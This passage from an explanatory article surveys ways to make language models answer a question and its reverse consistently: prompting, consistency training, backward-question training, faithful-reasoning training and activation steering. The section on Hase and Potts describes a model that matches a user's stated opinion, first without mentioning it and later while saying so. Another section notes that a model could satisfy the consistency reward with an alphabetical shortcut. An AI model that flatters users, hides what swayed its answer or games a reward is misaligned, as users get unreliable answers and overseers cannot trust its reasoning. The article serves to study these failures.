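| Self-posed questions | asks and answers three questions | 1 | a fact it would have overlooked | a false fact |
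| Verification first | checks a proposed answer | 1 | a condition it would have overlooked | missing knowledge |
| Reflexive prompting | answers in two orders and reviews both | 3 | a mistake that appears in only one order | the same mistake in both orders |
| Converse-first prompting | answers a reversed question | 3 in CCP, or 2 with a template | a misread relation or a lean towards yes | a false belief used both times |

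When a question compares two values, such as dates, it makes sense to try having the model state the facts first. This takes little extra work and gives the user both dates to check instead of only a yes. The case for converse-first prompting is stronger when the answer depends on interpreting a passage, because Kim and Hwang measured its gains on questions of that kind.

### Training a model to be consistent

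All these methods add work to every question. Training the model once to answer consistently could let the user ask only the direct question.

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, trained models that interpret images to give consistent answers to questions such as "Is the boy to the left of the cat?" They used three changes that reverse the correct answer: mirroring the picture, swapping the two objects in the question, and replacing "left" with "right". Other changes, such as cropping the picture without losing either object, leave the answer alone. The rule for combining them is simple:

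the correct answer flips if the number of reversing changes is odd, and stays the same if it is even.

Swapping the objects flips the answer, and so does replacing the relation with its opposite, so making both changes gives an equivalent question. Mirroring the picture as well flips the answer again if the question is about left and right, but not if it is about which object is closer to the camera.

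The researchers had the model answer each question and its altered version eight times. They then rewarded pairs of answers that followed the rule, without using the correct answers. If they had paired the answers at random, a model that guessed would have earned half the possible reward. They instead chose the pairing in which the fewest pairs followed the rule. With K answers to each version, this cuts the expected reward for guessing to about

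1/√(πK),

or 0.2 when K is 8. A model can then earn a high reward only if it answers both versions steadily.

The table shows average accuracy on four tasks: left and right, distance from the camera, size, and which of two objects is closer to a third.

| Model | Before training | Trained on consistency | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 58.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |

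This training made the answers more accurate as well as more consistent. It achieved most of the gain that training on correct answers would have given, and the improvement carried over from photographs of rooms to street scenes. When the researchers made 20% of the training labels wrong, consistency training did better than training on those labels (83.8% against 82.6% with all four tasks together).

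A model that was wrong every time would also earn the full reward, so it is not obvious that this training should work. Uscidda and colleagues think that the models already had the ability and that training brought it out. Both models started above 50% accuracy, so making their answers more consistent would tend to make more of them correct. If a model is usually wrong about some kind of question, the same training might make it wrong more consistently.

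A model could also give consistent answers while ignoring the picture, by always treating the object whose name comes first alphabetically as the one on the left. Its answers would flip correctly whenever the objects were swapped or the relation was reversed. Only mirroring the picture would expose this, and even that would not work for size or distance. The rise in accuracy on all four tasks shows that the models did not rely on this method, but the risk may be greater for text. A question like "Is A older than B?" has no picture to mirror, and a model that always called the alphabetically first person older would satisfy every reversal.

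The training also used more information than the phrase "without labels" implies. The researchers used 3D measurements to remove pairs of objects whose measurements were nearly equal. Someone without such measurements would have to deal with ties, for which the flipping rule fails.

After this kind of training, consistent answers to a question and its reverse are weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because it has learned to be consistent. The user needs questions with known answers to find out whether accuracy improved too.

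#### Training on backward questions

*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of reversal. If the original problem is to find the total when John has three apples and Emma has two, the backward problem is to find how many John has when the total is five and Emma has two. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the backward problems and the reasoning for both directions. The researchers then trained smaller models to solve the original problem, write the backward one and solve that too.

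The full method raised Mistral 7B's average accuracy on eight sets of questions from 50.6% to 63.2%, while training on the larger model's forward reasoning alone raised it only to 56.1%. On a set of questions about dates, accuracy was 39.6% before training, 48.5% with forward reasoning alone and 70.4% with the full method. The trained model answers only the original question, so it needs no extra calls. When Chen and colleagues trained it only to solve backward questions, its accuracy on some sets fell below that of the untrained model.

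These are gains in accuracy, and the researchers did not measure whether the models contradicted themselves less on yes-or-no questions. A backward problem is also not a converse in the sense used here.

#### Training the explanation

A model's written reasoning should help a reader predict how it would answer a related question. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write such reasoning. A second model read the reasoning and predicted the first model's answer to a changed question, and they rewarded the reasoning if the prediction was right.

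Some of their changes removed a hint from the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. After training, the second model was much better at detecting when a hint had changed the answer. On one set of questions it caught 87% of these cases, up from 12%, with few false alarms. General changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", are the closest to reversed questions, and for these the gains were only about 2 points.

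The training did not aim for truth or agreement, and accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that their husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no without mentioning the user's opinion. Afterwards, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and still answered no. The added text lets a reader see why the answer is unreliable but does not improve it.

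Telling a model to write more faithful reasoning helped much less than training did. The best prompt that Hase and Potts tried on Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below the trained model on their measure of detection.

#### Adjusting the model while it runs

Altering a model's internal activations as it reads a question can also change its behaviour, without any training. In "Is the cup to the left or right of the plate?", the cup is the object to locate and the plate is the reference point. *Who Is Left of Whom?* compared a model's activations for the same object in each role and used the average difference as a direction representing the role. It then added this direction to the activations for the cup and subtracted it from those for the plate, to strengthen the distinction between the two roles.

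They chose the settings using simple drawings of coloured shapes and applied them unchanged to photographs, or to text descriptions of the photographs. On the main set, the share of pairs with both answers right rose for all three models, whether they had images or text. But this measure mixes truth with agreement. If *a* is accuracy and *r* is the share of pairs with both answers right, then

contradictory pairs = 2(a − r) and pairs with both answers wrong = 1 − 2a + r.

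The next table applies these formulas to the results for models that read a text description. It assumes the accuracy figures cover both questions in every pair, as the number of questions suggests.

| Model | Accuracy | Both right | Contradictory | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral | 77.0 → 81.9 | 57.8 → 65.7 | 38.4 → 32.4 | 3.8 → 1.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 87.1 → 89.7 | 78.7 → 80.9 | 16.8 → 17.6 | 4.5 → 1.5 |
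| LLaVA-1.6 | 66.3 → 65.1 | 52.2 → 54.9 | 28.2 → 20.4 | 19.6 → 24.7 |

Pixtral became more accurate and contradicted itself less often. InternVL3.5 also became more accurate but contradicted itself slightly more often. LLaVA-1.6 contradicted itself much less, but many of its contradictory answers became consistent but wrong, and its accuracy fell slightly. The adjustment usually improved accuracy, which rose in the other six combinations of model and input.

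The adjustment adds no calls, but it requires access to the model's activations. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and only for left, right, above and below.

### When prompting still makes sense

Most people use a model they can't train or adjust internally. Converse-first prompting and verification first change only the text the user sends, so they work even if the company hides the model's reasoning. Wu and Yao report that verification first improved several such models with almost no extra computation.

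Prompting is also the better choice for a small number of questions, or for an unusual relation. Hase and Potts estimate that a small version of their training experiment costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours, but building good pairs of questions, removing ties and checking that accuracy has not fallen takes more effort. Training on one kind of question also may not help with others. Uscidda and colleagues found that training on one spatial task helped with the others, but Hase and Potts found no transfer between removing hints and making general changes to a question. It is unknown whether training on "left of" would help with "older than", but a user can write and test a reversed question about age in a few minutes.
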